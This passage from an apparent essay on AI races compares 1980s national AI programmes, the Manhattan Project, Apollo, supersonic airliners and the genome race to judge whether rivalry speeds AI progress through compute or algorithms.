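States have raced to develop AI before. In October 1981, Japanese officials presented a ten-year plan for "fifth generation" computers, which would use many processors at once to reason by formal logic. They hoped the machines would eventually hold conversations, translate languages and give expert advice. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that the United States could lose its lead in computing. Several governments responded to Japan's plan with programmes of their own.

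| Programme | Sponsor | Start | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japan | 1982 | ¥54 billion ($400 million) over ten years |
| Strategic Computing | US defence research agency, DARPA | 1983 | $1 billion over ten years |
| Alvey | Britain | 1983 | £350 million over five years, including £150 million from industry |
| ESPRIT | European Community | 1984 | 1.5 billion ECU (the euro's forerunner) in its first phase, half from industry |

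Rivalry clearly helped raise these budgets. The change was greatest in Britain, which had cut its support for AI after a damning official review in 1973. The totals overstate spending on AI, though, because the programmes also paid for work on chips and software engineering. DARPA's managers probably wanted a larger computing programme anyway and used competition with Japan to argue for it.

The programmes missed their main aims. Japan's researchers built working parallel computers, but few outsiders used them, and by 1992 ordinary machines were fast enough that special hardware was hard to justify. DARPA had promised a vehicle that could drive itself across country and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, but it delivered neither in a form the armed forces could use. The work did produce useful by-products, including better speech recognition and planning software that helped the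 army organise transport in the Gulf War.

These budgets did not bring AI much closer, which suggests that money was not the only obstacle. Governments had been watching one another, so several of them backed similar systems based on logic and hand-written rules. Neural networks, which led to today's language models, received only a small part of the funding. If the four programmes had taken different approaches, there would have been a better chance of one working.

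Even with the right idea, researchers in the 1980s would have lacked the computing power to carry it out. Training GPT-3 would have taken about five million years at the top speed of the Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985. No plausible rise in research spending could have made up for that. Today's developers have far more compute and a method that already works, so a failure on the same scale is less likely. The 1980s still show that a race can lead everyone to spend more on an approach that fails.

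The boom ended when DARPA cut its AI funding sharply in the late 1980s, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and many companies gave up on the field. Disappointment with the promises made during the race was one cause. Davidson's model leaves out this kind of reversal. If a race brings some research forward but leaves investors unwilling to fund more, later delays may cancel out the time it saved.

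### How far these cases apply to AI

Whether AI spending today exceeds peak spending on the Manhattan Project or Apollo, as a share of American GDP, depends on what one counts. The capital spending of five large technology companies came to 2.3 percent of GDP in the first nine months of 2026, almost three times the combined peak shares of the two projects. The earlier rough estimate for research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, $15 billion a quarter, is about 0.2 percent of GDP, or half the peak share of either project. That estimate leaves out salaries and all of Google's and Meta's research. The Manhattan Project's costs also included its factories, so a fair comparison would count some of the data centres.

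People who cite these projects usually choose them because they succeeded. Suppose governments start 20 crash programmes and five reach their goals. If people remember all five successes but only three of the 15 failures, the success rate among remembered programmes is 63 percent instead of 25. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by citing only Japan's Fifth Generation project. A fairer sample would include every programme whose sponsors justified it by pointing to a rival, including cancelled ones.

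Rivalry between countries got two supersonic airliners built quickly despite the difficulty, but neither led to a lasting industry. The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on the last day of 1968, two months before the British and French Concorde, but it carried passengers for only seven months. The United States had also entered the race, but Congress stopped funding the American airliner in 1971.

Stine's comparison also includes US energy research, which people seldom use as a model. After the oil crisis of 1973, the United States spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on it over 35 years, more than it had spent on Apollo. Between 1975 and 1980 the yearly budget matched Apollo's average of $7 billion. Observers generally regard the results as less impressive. Stine points to several differences, including that the energy programme had no single goal and that private buyers had to want the resulting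 technology, whereas the government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket.

AI falls somewhere between the two. Its developers have clear rivals, as NASA did, but they sell to private customers and don't agree on what would count as human-level AI. Everyone could see whether an astronaut had landed on the Moon, but AI companies could spend years improving whatever their customers want or benchmarks measure without getting much closer to human-level AI.

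The kind of work that remains probably matters even more. In December 1942, the month Roosevelt gave final approval, physicists in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction. They still faced extremely hard problems, but they knew the basic physics. Apollo's engineers combined and improved existing technologies, and the genome scientists had machines that could already read DNA. In all these cases, extra money could buy more of something that worked, whereas the Fifth Generation's sponsors were paying for an unproven idea.

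Building data centres to train larger models with known methods resembles building the Manhattan Project's uranium plants at Oak Ridge. The famous successes, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, are therefore better evidence of how fast a race can expand compute than of how fast it can improve algorithms. Still, much algorithmic progress comes from many small engineering improvements, for which Apollo may be a reasonable comparison. If human-level AI needs a new idea as important as the transformer, the AI race of the 1980s is a better guide.

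Almost none of the historical evidence measures algorithms directly. Gross and Sampat count patents, Kantor and Whalley measure factory output, and Williams counts scientific papers and medical tests. One episode in the genome race bears more directly on algorithms. In the spring of 2000, the public project had most of its DNA fragments but no program that could put them together properly. Jim Kent, a graduate student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wrote one in about four weeks. It finished its first assembly on June 22, three days before Celera finished its own. A deadline and a rival evidently made him work very fast. But Kent knew exactly what the program had to do, and AI researchers looking for a better training method often lack such a clear goal.

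The cost of sequencing is the nearest equivalent to algorithmic efficiency, since it measures what researchers must spend to get the same result. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001, about $9 million in 2007 and less than $10,000 by 2012. The race of 1998 to 2000 had led laboratories to buy more of the best existing machines. The much larger fall in cost after 2007 came from new kinds of machine, which manufacturers developed in ordinary competition, with some public grants.
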